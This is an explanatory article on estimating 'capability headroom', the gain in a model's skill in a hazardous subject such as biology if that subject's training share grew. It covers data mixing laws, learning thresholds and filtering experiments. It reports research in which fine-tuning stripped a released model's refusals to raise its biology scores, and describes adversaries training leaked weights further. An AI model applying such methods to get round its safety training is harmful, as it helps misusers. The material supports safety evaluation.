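# Estimating how much an AI model's skill would grow if scarce training data were increased

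## What is capability headroom?

Capability headroom is how much a specified increase in relevant training data would improve an AI model's skill, beyond the best score anyone can get from the current model. The idea matters most for language models, and for subjects where skill can do harm, such as parts of biology and computer security. Developers test their models in these subjects before release, and a low score counts in favour of releasing. But a model can score low either because the work is beyond it or because its training data contained very little text on the subject. In the second case, more text might raise the score a great deal, and the developer's test would not show this.

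### How a language model gets its skills

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. During training, a program shows the model a very large number of tokens and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token a little better. Most developers keep the details of training private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for one family of open models, so it is a convenient example.

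In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the Olmo models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages. Midtraining followed, on 100 billion tokens with a much larger share of maths, code and question-answering. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, but the word usually means a late stage of pretraining in which selected material gets a larger share. Fine-tuning then trains the finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Some fine-tuning gives the model worked examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning, another kind of fine-tuning, the model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Pretraining and midtraining together used over 90% of the computation that went into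 Olmo 3.

A subject's training share is the fraction of training tokens that come from it. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) represents the mixture as a list of weights, one for each subject or source. No weight is negative and they add up to 1, so one share can rise only if others fall. In Olmo 3's pretraining, code made up 6.9% of the tokens, web pages about maths made up 2.6%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%, which was still 2.5 billion tokens.

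### The definition

Write P(s) for a model's score in a subject whose training share is s. The headroom for a rise in share from s to s′ is then

P(s′) − P(s)

where both models have the same size, the same total number of training tokens and the same training method, and where P(s) is the best score that skilled evaluators can draw out. P(s′) needs the same effort behind it, or the comparison is unfair. If the measure is held-out loss, a model's average prediction error on text outside its training set, lower is better and the subtraction runs the other way.

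A model has no single headroom, because the figure depends on the new share s′ and on where the extra text comes from. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) increased the share by repeating text. For each model size, they fixed the total number of tokens, made between one and seven passes over a stock of specialist text (code, maths, Wikipedia or medicine), and filled the remainder with ordinary web text. A stock equal to 2.5% of the total has a share of 2.5% after one pass and 10% after four. Each added pass displaces some web text, so the measured gain is net of whatever that web text would have taught. The gain can also be negative, because error in the specialist subject rose again past a certain number of passes.

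P(s′) describes a model that nobody has trained yet, so we can't measure it on the existing model. This causes most of the difficulty in estimating headroom.

### What headroom leaves out

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's ordinary score and the best score it can get with skills it already has. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, credits the evaluation group Apollo Research with observing that models which fail on a bare prompt often succeed once testers add tools and better supporting software. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download and train further, is an extreme case. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the released version scored zero on one free-response biology test. Its safety training had led it to refuse to answer, so the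 score was a poor measure of its knowledge. After further training that rewarded compliance and included biology practice, the model passed the human expert baseline on that test.

In principle headroom begins where elicitation ends. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, drew up elicitation guidelines that help to place the line. They separate "spurious" failures, such as refusals and badly formatted prompts, from "real" ones that have no obvious fix, and lack of domain knowledge is on the list of real failures. Evaluators should repair every spurious failure, make an honest attempt at the real ones during development, and count against the model whatever real failures remain in the final test. Under this procedure a model that has barely seen a subject ends up with the same kind of mark as one that cannot learn it. (METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and had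 not confirmed by experiment that the categories hold up.)

The line between eliciting skill and adding it is blurred in practice, because fine-tuning can do both. Wallace and colleagues attribute their gains in biology partly to the model no longer refusing and partly to greater skill. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts fine-tuning as a means of elicitation, aims for the effort a motivated bad actor would make, and concedes that there is no clear point at which to stop. The European Union's AI Code of Practice has a similar standard. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), it requires elicitation to match the capabilities of potential misusers. A sensible working rule is to treat training that teaches a model to comply, use a tool or follow a format as elicitation, and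 to treat training on a large body of new subject text as an increase in data.

Capability headroom also excludes gains from making the model larger. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. When the biographies' share of the mix was held fixed, models below a certain size recalled almost none of the biographical facts, while slightly larger ones recalled more than 60%. Someone comparing a new model with a smaller predecessor might attribute a similar jump to data even though the data's share had not changed.

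Headroom compares two models, whereas "uplift", a common term in AI safety, compares a person who has a model with a person who does not. For instance, OpenAI's threshold for high biological risk is whether a model gives novices meaningful help that they would otherwise lack. Headroom can be large even when uplift would barely change. A model might gain many points by absorbing textbooks that anyone can look up, and its users would be hardly any better off.

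### Share and quantity

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and 0.01% of them concern some subject. That is 1.5 billion tokens, a large library by human standards. Raising the share to 1% takes 150 billion, which means a hundred passes over the same text or a great deal of new or rewritten text. The general rule, in the form that Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, give it, is

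passes = share × total tokens ÷ distinct tokens in the subject

The name for all the ways of raising a share, whether by adding new text, repeating old text or rewriting it, is upsampling.

A hundred passes over the scarce text is far too many. Sedova and colleagues did more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a scarce kind of text, such as German or maths, with plentiful general text. Repeating the scarce text was worthwhile up to 15 or 20 times, depending on the size of the model and the amount of scarce text. Beyond that point, the model began to memorise the documents and its error on unseen text rose. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also reports this rise, whereas earlier formulas had predicted that error would level off.

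Twenty passes over 1.5 billion tokens make 30 billion, only 0.2% of 15 trillion. To reach 1% in twenty passes, the developer would need 7.5 billion distinct tokens, five times the original stock. Li and colleagues found that fewer passes worked best, about five for maths and fewer still for medical text. At five passes, the developer would need 30 billion distinct tokens, twenty times the original stock. Their specialist text took up at least 2.5% of training on a single pass, mostly far more than in Sedova and colleagues' runs, which may explain part of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it if Li and colleagues are right that the best number of passes hardly changes with the size of the stock. Sedova and colleagues' largest model had 805 million parameters, so I would not rely on either limit at the scale of 15 trillion tokens.

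Practice is closer to the lower figure. The Olmo 3 team made about four and a half passes over 34 billion tokens of maths pages, for a total of 152 billion, and avoided repeating any subject more than roughly four to seven times.

Rewriting can supply much more. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a set of 486 billion tokens that a language model produced by rephrasing web pages, over three times what the example calls for. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) gives some evidence that such text helps. A model with 22 billion parameters reached an error of 0.983 bits per byte with rewritten text in the mixture, against 1.061 for natural text alone at the same budget. These figures come from general text, and rewriting may work less well on a small specialist literature. It is also unclear whether rewriting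 helps because it varies the wording or because the model doing the rewriting adds information that the original documents lack. If it adds information, the rewritten text partly counts as new material, and the headroom depends on how good the rewriting model is.

### Why a low score is ambiguous

An evaluation gives one point, P(s), on a curve whose shape the evaluator does not know, and that point can reveal little about the rest of the curve. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, a model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the invented biographies at any tested share of the training data up to 30%, but about 80% of the facts at 40%. A tester who saw only the model at 30% would have recorded almost total failure and had no sign that recall would rise so sharply at the next step. Those shares are far higher than any hazardous subject would have in practice, though the threshold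 falls as models grow.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that models scored poorly on medical exam questions for different reasons. Their smaller models were too weak for the questions to give any useful signal, even with medical text in training. Models with 1.8 billion parameters also did poorly when trained on ordinary web text, so the researchers switched to an educational selection with enough biomedical material. When they removed the medical text from that selection, models of the same size scored around chance on two medical exams. The small models were limited by their size and the larger ones by their data, but an evaluator could not tell this from the scores alone.

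Separating the causes requires a comparison. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares models of identical design, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, trained with and without text related to biological threats. The models trained without it did much worse on questions about that subject and about as well as the others on general tests. Since size and total training were equal, the missing text must account for the difference. The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. An evaluator can run this open-book check on any model without training another one, and a good result suggests that knowledge is what the model lacks. It doesn't establish that the model could do hard work in the subject once taught, since finding an answer in a passage is fairly easy.

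### Proxy subjects

Researchers often run these experiments on a proxy subject, a harmless one studied in place of a hazardous one. Safety is an obvious reason, but Rathi and Radford say they used a proxy because they could not afford to train models large enough to show any dangerous skill. They therefore tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, a closely related subject. This stood in for removing a dangerous skill without losing the useful skills related to it.

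O'Brien and colleagues used a test closer to the hazard: WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that experts consider related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so the researchers also built versions that are harder to game.

A result on a proxy skill applies to the hazardous skill only if both depend on text in a similar way. This is plausible for factual recall but much less certain for hands-on laboratory technique, where written sources may leave out much of what matters.

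### Who could raise the share

The developer can increase the scarce data most easily, by changing the training mixture for its next model or for a new round of midtraining. A rival developer can do the same in its own model, even if the original developer restricts access. The cost of a complete training run varies widely, but it is no longer prohibitive for a mid-sized model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate the full cost of training their 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million in rented computing.

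People who download an open-weight model, or steal a closed one, cannot change the original training mixture and can only add text at the end. In a companion report to its guidelines, METR (2024) names malicious or reckless outsiders as one source of later gains, particularly after a theft of the weights. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train it much further. In the example of 15 trillion tokens, raising the subject's overall share to 1% by adding text at the end would take about 150 billion more tokens of subject text. The heaviest fine-tuning attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried used about 300 million tokens. Adding text also increases total training, so the gain is no longer exactly P(s′) − P(s), and text added late may not have the same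 effect as text mixed in from the start.

Evaluators who treat today's best score as the limit for all these actors are making the ceiling assumption, which is the premise that a model's currently measured capability bounds what anyone could do with it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) rejects this assumption because a provider's evaluation is only a lower bound.

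## How does skill in a subject depend on its share of training data?

Headroom is the difference between two points on the curve P(s), so an evaluator who knew the curve could calculate headroom without training another model. Several research groups have fitted formulas, which they call data mixing laws, to curves of this kind. Like the definition of headroom, these laws compare models that have the same size and total training but different mixtures. However, they predict held-out loss, and researchers use task scores only as a later check. Developers want these laws to help them pick a good mixture of plentiful text before paying for a large training run, so most of the experiments use shares well above what a scarce subject would have.

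### Smooth laws for loss

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with only two kinds of text, program code and general web pages. They trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, from 25% to 75% code, and found that the loss on each kind of text followed an exponential curve in its own share:

L = c + k × exp(t × s)

Here L is the held-out loss in the subject and s is the subject's training share. The constant c is the loss that remains whatever the mixture, k is the size of the part that the mixture can change, and t sets how fast that part shrinks as the share grows (t is negative when the text helps). With more subjects, every share enters the formula. For subject i,

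Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ × exp(tᵢ₁s₁ + tᵢ₂s₂ + …)

where tᵢⱼ is the effect that training text from subject j has on the loss in subject i. For most pairs of different subjects this effect was close to zero, so a subject's loss depended mainly on its own text. There were exceptions. Dialogue helped with internet text, for instance, and code and maths problems made the loss on prose worse.

Ye and colleagues tested the formula on three subjects by fitting it to 24 mixtures and predicting the losses on eight others. The average error was 0.037 for code, where losses ranged from about 1 to 3, and less than 0.01 for books and web pages. They say the formula predicts well because shares can only lie between 0 and 1, so predicting a new mixture mostly means interpolating between mixtures already tried.

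The exponential law holds for one model size and one length of training. To predict the loss of a larger model, Ye and colleagues trained models of 70 to 410 million parameters on 20 mixtures for 30 billion tokens each. For each mixture, they extrapolated the loss to longer training and then to a model of one billion parameters. They fitted the mixing law to these extrapolated losses and used it to choose a mixture. A one-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture needed 73% of the training steps to match the default mixture's result. They also applied the method to a model that had already finished pretraining. Using four trial mixtures, they found the share of new Python code at which the model improved on code without getting worse at other tasks.

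Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, used a power law and put the length of training into the formula:

L = (A / s^α) × (B / n^β + C)

The number of training steps is n, and A, B, C, α and β are constants that the researchers fit separately for each subject. If training length stays the same, each doubling of the share multiplies the loss by the same factor, 2^−α. In this law, a subject's loss does not depend on the shares of the other subjects. The models were small (about 280 million parameters), but the mixtures had up to 22 subjects. When Ge and colleagues fitted the law to the earlier part of a training run and predicted the loss at the end, the average error was below 0.2% and the worst was 0.95%. That was a fairly easy test, because they measured loss every 5 billion tokens and the runs ended at about 100 billion. In a harder test, they predicted the loss for two mixtures that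 they had not used in the fitting. The law accounted for about 97% of the variation in loss for the average subject in the 22-subject mixtures, and 79% for the worst. Much of that variation is the fall in loss as training goes on, so even these figures are weak evidence about the effect of share by itself.

Model size enters the formula in work by Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*. Their additive law is

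L = E + 1 / (C₁s₁^γ₁ + C₂s₂^γ₂ + …) + A / N^α + B / D^β

with N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and E for a floor that nothing in the formula can lower. Each C and γ describes how much one subject's text reduces the loss that the researchers want to predict. Their joint law is the same except that A and B also vary with the mixture. They fitted both laws to models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with between 20 and 60 mixtures at each size, and tested them on models of 3 and 7 billion. The additive law's error was 0.31% on a large web collection and 4.45% on Wikipedia. The joint law cut the Wikipedia error to 2.09% but raised the error on code from 1.17% to 2.51%. In a separate experiment, 10 to 20 mixtures were enough to fit the laws well.

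The choice between the two versions matters a good deal for headroom. Under the additive law, the difference in loss between two mixtures is the same for a model of any size, so an evaluator could measure headroom in loss on a small model and apply the figure directly to a large one. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey that the additive form amounts to assuming that the ranking of mixtures hardly changes with scale. Ye and colleagues cite several studies in which the ranking does change, so they extrapolate each mixture separately before comparing them. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) also accounts for scale by building model capacity into the law. It reports better benchmark accuracy from its chosen mixtures in models with up to 55 billion parameters, of which about 1.2 billion are active at a time.

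A good formula can still lead to a poor choice of data mixture if its parameters are inaccurate. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared existing methods for choosing mixtures in *Aioli* and traced the methods' inconsistent results to inaccurate parameter values in their mixing laws.

### The same data, two very different forecasts

Suppose that a developer trains small models with some subject at 10%, 25% and 40% of the mixture, and measures losses of 2.52, 2.30 and 2.19. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) The power law L = 2 × s^−0.1 passes through all three points. So does the exponential law L = 2.095 + 0.691 × exp(−4.91 × s), and between 10% and 40% the two curves stay within 0.01 of each other. Below 10% they separate:

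| Training share | Loss, power law | Loss, exponential law |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| 25% | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 10% | 2.52 | 2.52 |
| 1% | 3.17 | 2.75 |
| 0.1% | 3.99 | 2.78 |

If the developer raises the subject's share from 0.1% to 1%, the power law predicts that loss will fall by 0.82, while the exponential law predicts a fall of 0.03. A developer with data only from the top three rows cannot tell whether raising the share would reduce loss a lot or hardly at all.

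Each curve has a weakness near zero. The power law gives an infinite loss at a share of zero, and Ye and colleagues rejected it for that reason. Real models have moderate losses even on subjects missing from their training, because other text teaches them much of the language. The exponential curve is nearly straight at small shares, so it predicts that raising a subject's share from 0 to 0.1% helps hardly more than raising it from 9.9% to 10%. That is hard to believe for a subject with its own vocabulary and basic facts. Shukor and colleagues' formula avoids both problems, since text from other subjects keeps the loss finite and, if γ is below 1, the first additions of a subject's own text help most. But their main fitting runs only used shares of about 10% or more. They also assumed an unlimited supply of fresh text in every subject, which they say is unrealistic for very scarce sources.

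Ge and colleagues tested much smaller shares, down to 0.07% for a collection of maths problems, and the loss in each subject closely followed a power law within the tested range. This is the best evidence here that the curve is steep at small shares, and so that a scarce subject can have a lot of room to improve. But it comes from six mixtures at one small model size, and 0.07% is seven times the share in the earlier example of a subject with 1.5 billion tokens out of 15 trillion.

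### Why the rest of the mixture matters

The fitted formulas show that a subject's loss can depend on what else is in the mixture, but they don't explain why. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers a theory that treats each subject as a long list of skills, ordered from the most common to the rarest. Common skills, such as grammar and simple arithmetic, appear in every subject, while each rare skill belongs to only one. A model has room for a limited number of skills, and training reduces the overall loss most when that room goes to the skills whose absence would raise that loss most. Once the model has the common skills, the rare skills of all the subjects compete for the remaining room.

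Let xᵢ be how far down subject i's list the model gets. The loss in that subject is then roughly

Lᵢ = cᵢ / xᵢ^bᵢ + Aᵢ / (D × sᵢ)^aᵢ + Eᵢ

The first term comes from skills the model has no room for. The second comes from skills it has room for but has had too little training on, and it depends on D × sᵢ, the number of training tokens from the subject. Eᵢ is the floor on the loss. Because the total room is fixed, xᵢ depends on every subject's share. If a developer kept a subject at 1% of the mixture but replaced some easy text elsewhere with text full of rare skills, the loss in the unchanged subject could go up.

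The theory also suggests how quickly more data should help. When a subject is a small part of the mixture and all the exponents b equal 1, xᵢ grows roughly with the square root of the share, so quadrupling the share doubles xᵢ and halves the first term. This may not hold at very small shares. Dai and Zheng assume that the model always learns the common skills, so xᵢ cannot fall below the point on the list where these end. If a subject's share is too small for the model to have room for any of its rare skills, xᵢ stays at that minimum, and a modest rise in share does not change the first term.

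Dai and Zheng compared their formula with the older ones on 64 models of one billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on different mixtures of 17 subjects. They fitted each law to some of the models and predicted the losses of the rest:

| Law | Average relative error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and Zheng, full formula | 1.53% | 0.034 |
| Dai and Zheng, competition for room only | 2.06% | 0.051 |
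| Shukor and colleagues, additive | 2.21% | 0.052 |
| Ge and colleagues | 2.96% | 0.144 |
| Ye and colleagues | 6.99% | 0.059 |

The theory does best on both measures and uses far fewer constants than the additive law. The exponential law has the highest relative error but a much lower absolute error than the power law, so it is probably least accurate on subjects where loss is already low. The exponential law did much better in Shukor and colleagues' comparison on four subjects, where its errors were all below 0.5%.

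The derivation strictly applies only to linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, and the match with language models is empirical. The assumption that each rare skill belongs to only one subject is also doubtful for the subjects that matter most in safety, since much of the specialised knowledge in one part of biology is useful in another. Dai and Zheng found that their formula still fitted artificial data well when up to 40% of the rare skills overlapped, but overlap would change the meaning of headroom as well as the fit. If a model has already learned part of a skill from text on a neighbouring subject, more text on the subject itself would add less.

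### Counting the documents behind a fact

Before most of this work on mixtures, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, directly measured the effect of data on task scores. For each trivia question, they counted the relevant training documents, meaning those that mentioned both the main subject of the question and the answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, these were documents that named both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% with 10,000. Over that thousandfold range, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in relevant documents, or about 3 with each doubling.

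The counting method was rough. When the researchers read a sample of 300 documents, they found that a third contained the answer to the question and another 27% had some relevant information. Rare facts might also have been harder for some other reason, but people given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether relevant documents caused the higher accuracy by deleting them. They trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on a large web collection, grouped questions by their number of relevant documents and picked 100 from each group. They then deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Some of that fall may have occurred because the second model was weaker overall, since the deletions removed about 30%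 of the collection and shortened its training run by the same proportion. Accuracy barely changed on questions that originally had few relevant documents, because the first model could not answer those either. In studies of headroom, deleting a subject that a model hardly knows will therefore show almost no effect, however much the model would gain from more data on it.

Later work also finds that frequency matters, but that it does not fully determine what a model learns or retains. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a one-billion-parameter model learned and forgot between checkpoints. Over one interval, the model learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared between one and ten times, and forgot about 5% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) examined models that received further training on updated facts.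 The strongest predictor of whether a model learned an update was how often the person, place or other named thing had appeared in the original training. Models learned facts about familiar names but soon lost them, and learned little or nothing about rare ones. If this holds more widely, the first data added in a thinly covered subject may improve skill less than the same amount would in a familiar one, at least when it is added after pretraining.

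### When recall stays at zero

All the curves so far are smooth, at least on average. Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies produced something much closer to a sudden jump. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, main subject of study and employer, all chosen at random, so a model could only know them by memorising them. The researchers asked models to complete sentences about these facts, such as where a person was born, and counted only exact matches as correct.

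When biographies made up 25% of the training mixture, models with 70 million parameters recalled 0.8% of the facts in a set of 320,000 biographies, about what random guessing would score. They recalled 7.3% at a share of 30%, 27.5% at 35% and 58.1% at 45%. Recall in the 410-million-parameter models jumped at similar shares, between 30% and 40%, but those models had four times as many biographies to learn, so the two thresholds are not comparable. Their jump may also look sharper than it was, because Gu and colleagues tested them only at shares 10 percentage points apart.

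Training for much longer did not help below the threshold. At a share of 20%, the researchers trained the smaller model for 16 times as long and the larger one for four times as long. Recall was still near zero, even though the smaller model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times. Just above the threshold, training worked, but slowly. At a share of 25%, the smaller model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps to reach 40% recall as the trend from higher shares suggested.

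The same pattern appeared in simple reasoning. Gu and colleagues put exercises on finding the slope of a line into a collection of maths pages and varied the collection's share of the training data. Models again went from failing to succeeding over a narrow range of shares. In a typical run with the collection at 40%, training included fewer than 5% of the possible exercises. The model still correctly answered 60% of test exercises drawn at random from the full range, so it had learned a method rather than memorized answers.

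### Why limited capacity produces a threshold

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by considering how a model of limited capacity can best reduce its loss. The model can store M bits of information, or about two bits per parameter by an estimate they cite. Fact text makes up a share s of the training mixture and web text the remaining 1 − s, and the two have no information in common.

Start with the facts. Let p be how often any one fact comes up within the fact text, and suppose that it is the same for all of them. Storing one more bit about the facts lowers the loss on fact text by p. Fact text is only a share s of the whole, so the overall loss falls by

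s × p

This saving is the same for the first bit and the last, until the model has stored every fact.

Web text has diminishing returns, because a model can pick up its commonest patterns cheaply and must then turn to rarer ones. Suppose that the loss on web text follows the usual power law, C + A / m^a, when the model spends m bits on it. One more bit then lowers the overall loss by approximately

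(1 − s) × a × A / m^(a+1)

which gets smaller as m grows.

The best use of each bit is wherever the saving is larger. For a small m this is always web text. If web text still offers the larger saving when m has reached the full capacity M, nothing is left for the facts and recall is zero. The first facts get in only when the two savings are equal at m = M:

s × p / (1 − s) = a × A / M^(a+1)

For small shares 1 − s is close to 1, so the critical share is roughly

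s* = a × A / (p × M^(a+1))

If the model becomes larger, all of the additional capacity goes to facts until the model has stored every one, because using that capacity for web text would reduce the loss by less. A slightly larger model can therefore store most of the biographies when a slightly smaller one stores none. Raising the share at a fixed size moves capacity from web text to facts more gradually, which fits the steep but not vertical climb in the 70-million-parameter models. Because the argument assumes that training has already found the best use of the capacity, it also explains why longer training did not help at a share of 20%.

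The formula predicts that the critical frequency of a fact should be inversely proportional to model size raised to the power a + 1. To test this, the researchers gave 10,000 biographies a combined 1% share of the training data, made some much more frequent than others, and looked for the frequency at which recall dropped below 80% in models of different sizes. The measured exponent was 1.15, compared with 1.28 from the formula. At 1.15, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

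The other prediction is that spreading the same share over more facts should make all of them harder to learn, since each one comes up less often. When 1.28 million biographies made up 20% of the training data for a 410-million-parameter model, it recalled practically none of them. When the same share covered only 800,000 of those biographies, it recalled 1.2%, and with 720,000 it recalled 39.8%. So an evaluator cannot tell from the share alone whether a subject is above or below its threshold. At the same share, a narrow subject that repeats a few central facts could be well above its threshold while a broad one is far below.

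### Do real subjects have thresholds?

Invented biographies are unusual text because every fact appears equally often, no fact helps a reader guess another, and the same few sentence patterns recur. Real subjects contain easy and hard facts, and some appear thousands of times more often than others. Gu and colleagues therefore expect jumps to be less obvious in real data, but they expect single facts or procedures to still have thresholds.

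That would reconcile their results with the smooth curve in Kandpal and colleagues' work. Suppose each fact has its own threshold, and these are spread so evenly over a wide range of frequencies that roughly the same number of new facts pass their thresholds each time a subject's share doubles. The average score would then rise steadily with the logarithm of the share, even though the model learns each fact abruptly. *LMEnt* suggests that these thresholds are not strict in natural text, since the model sometimes learned a rare fact and lost a common one.

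The thresholds in the main experiments were also at shares of 25% to 40%, while even a well-covered specialist subject might have only 1%. Much of this difference is explained by model size, because larger models have lower thresholds. If the measured exponent of 1.15 continued to hold, a model with 70 billion parameters, a thousand times more than the smallest one tested, would learn the same 320,000 biographies from a share of about 0.01%. This is a very long extrapolation, and a subject with ten times as many facts would need ten times the share. But it suggests that a scarce subject's share of a large model's training data could plausibly be on either side of the threshold. The experiment with a combined share of 1% is further evidence that thresholds can occur in mixtures a developer might use.

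The evidence from larger models is weaker than it appears. Gu and colleagues also saw jumps in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but trained them on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively. The argument from capacity assumes thorough training, and a large model trained briefly may fail for other reasons. The researchers also tested published models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on questions about real people and things, using Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact was. Larger models reached 60% accuracy on less popular facts, and the popularity needed to reach it again followed a power law, with a slope that varied between families. This supports the link between size and rarity but does not show a jump, because accuracy that rises smoothly with popularity would also cross 60% at some point. The relationship is also imprecise. When the researchers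 used it to estimate the size of GPT-4, they got a range of 80 billion to 3.3 trillion parameters.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) also found learning in stages on natural text, though over the course of training rather than across mixtures. It identified three phases as models learned to compare named things, and controlled experiments showed that the make-up of the training data determines which phases appear and when. The same phases occurred in the OLMo-2 models, with up to 32 billion parameters. The task is narrow, but the result makes stepwise learning harder to dismiss as a peculiarity of tiny models and invented facts.

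A flat score after a small increase in data is therefore weak evidence of low headroom. If a subject is below its threshold, doubling its share of the training data would not raise the score, but doubling it again might raise it greatly. A smooth rise in the score is more reassuring because it suggests that the test covers many facts with different thresholds, but it would not rule out a sudden gain in a procedure that the test hardly covers.

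### Why a smooth fall in loss need not bring a smooth rise in skill

Mixing laws predict loss well, at least within the range of training data shares that researchers have tried. But safety evaluators care about whether a model can answer a question or finish a task, and that ability can change quite differently from loss.

Part of the reason is that loss gives credit for each token, while many tests give credit only for a complete answer. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, raising that chance from 80% to 95% raises the chance of a perfect answer from about 1% to 36%. A gradual improvement in prediction then looks like a sudden new ability. Something similar happened in Gu and colleagues' tests. At a share of 40%, the 70-million-parameter models got 46% of birth cities right but only 17% of birth dates, which require a correct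 day, month and year together.

Strict marking cannot fully explain their thresholds, because the loss on the biographies also jumped. A smooth mixing law would therefore have failed to predict the change, even in loss alone. This is a more serious problem for forecasting than a badly chosen test, because more lenient marking would not fix it.

Loss is also an average over all the tokens in a text, and most tokens in a specialist document are ordinary words. A model can therefore lower its loss substantially by learning how a subject's documents usually sound, without learning the facts or methods that a test covers. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* trained a one-billion-parameter model on the same documents 100 times. The model's perplexity, another way of expressing loss, fell early and then stayed flat. Its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and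 then collapsed, and its accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped within the first ten. Perplexity alone would not have shown that continued training was doing harm.

Comparisons of whole mixtures show the same mismatch in a milder form. Ge and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model on a mixture that Ye and colleagues' law had recommended. The model's loss fell faster than with the default mixture, but its scores on question-answering tasks were about the same. (Ge and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own, which did improve the scores.)

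Shukor and colleagues trained several models with 7 billion parameters on different mixtures of the same seven sources. One model used the default mixture, and another used the mixture that their law predicted would give the lowest loss on a small, high-quality set of instructions and answers. The two models scored within a point of each other on three tests of everyday reasoning, and the second scored three points lower on a set of hard science questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, the default model scored 25%, the score expected from guessing, and the other scored 37%. Both models were the same size and were trained on 150 billion tokens, so the 12-point gain came from the mixture alone. The default model's score gave no indication that this gain was possible.

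## What happens when a subject is removed from a language model's training?

Researchers can measure headroom directly at the low end of the curve by running a data ablation, which means training comparable models with and without certain text. The subject they leave out is the withheld subject. If it has a share s₀ close to zero in the filtered model's training and its ordinary share s₁ in the unfiltered model's, then

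P(s₁) − P(s₀)

is the filtered model's headroom for a rise from s₀ to s₁. Nobody has to predict P(s₁), because the second model exists.

An experiment without that second model is much less informative. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) makes this point about Evo 2, a genome model whose developers left virus data out of its training. Later training on viral genomes improved some of its abilities, but nobody knows how well it would have performed without the filtering.

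The subtraction only covers the part of the curve between almost no text on the subject and the ordinary amount. A developer who wants to know what doubling the subject's share would do for a normal model needs the next part, which may be flatter, or steeper if the subject contains many facts that are still below their thresholds. The gap also includes the effect of whatever replaced the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, kept total training equal by showing their filtered models a little of the remaining text twice.

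### A subject related to biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They put more scientific text than usual into midtraining so that the unfiltered model would do well on WMDP-Bio, the proxy test. This probably made the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models wider than an ordinary mixture would have.

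Their filter had two stages. A keyword search flagged any document with at least two terms from a list, and a classifier could then clear a flagged document. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. The weak filter was the same in pretraining but used the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

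| Proxy questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All multiple-choice questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| Multiple-choice, guessable | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% |
| Multiple-choice, not guessable | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| Completion format | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |

Random guessing would score 25% in every row. In the completion format, the researchers present each of the four answers to the model separately, calculate the probability it assigns to each, and count the most probable one as its choice.

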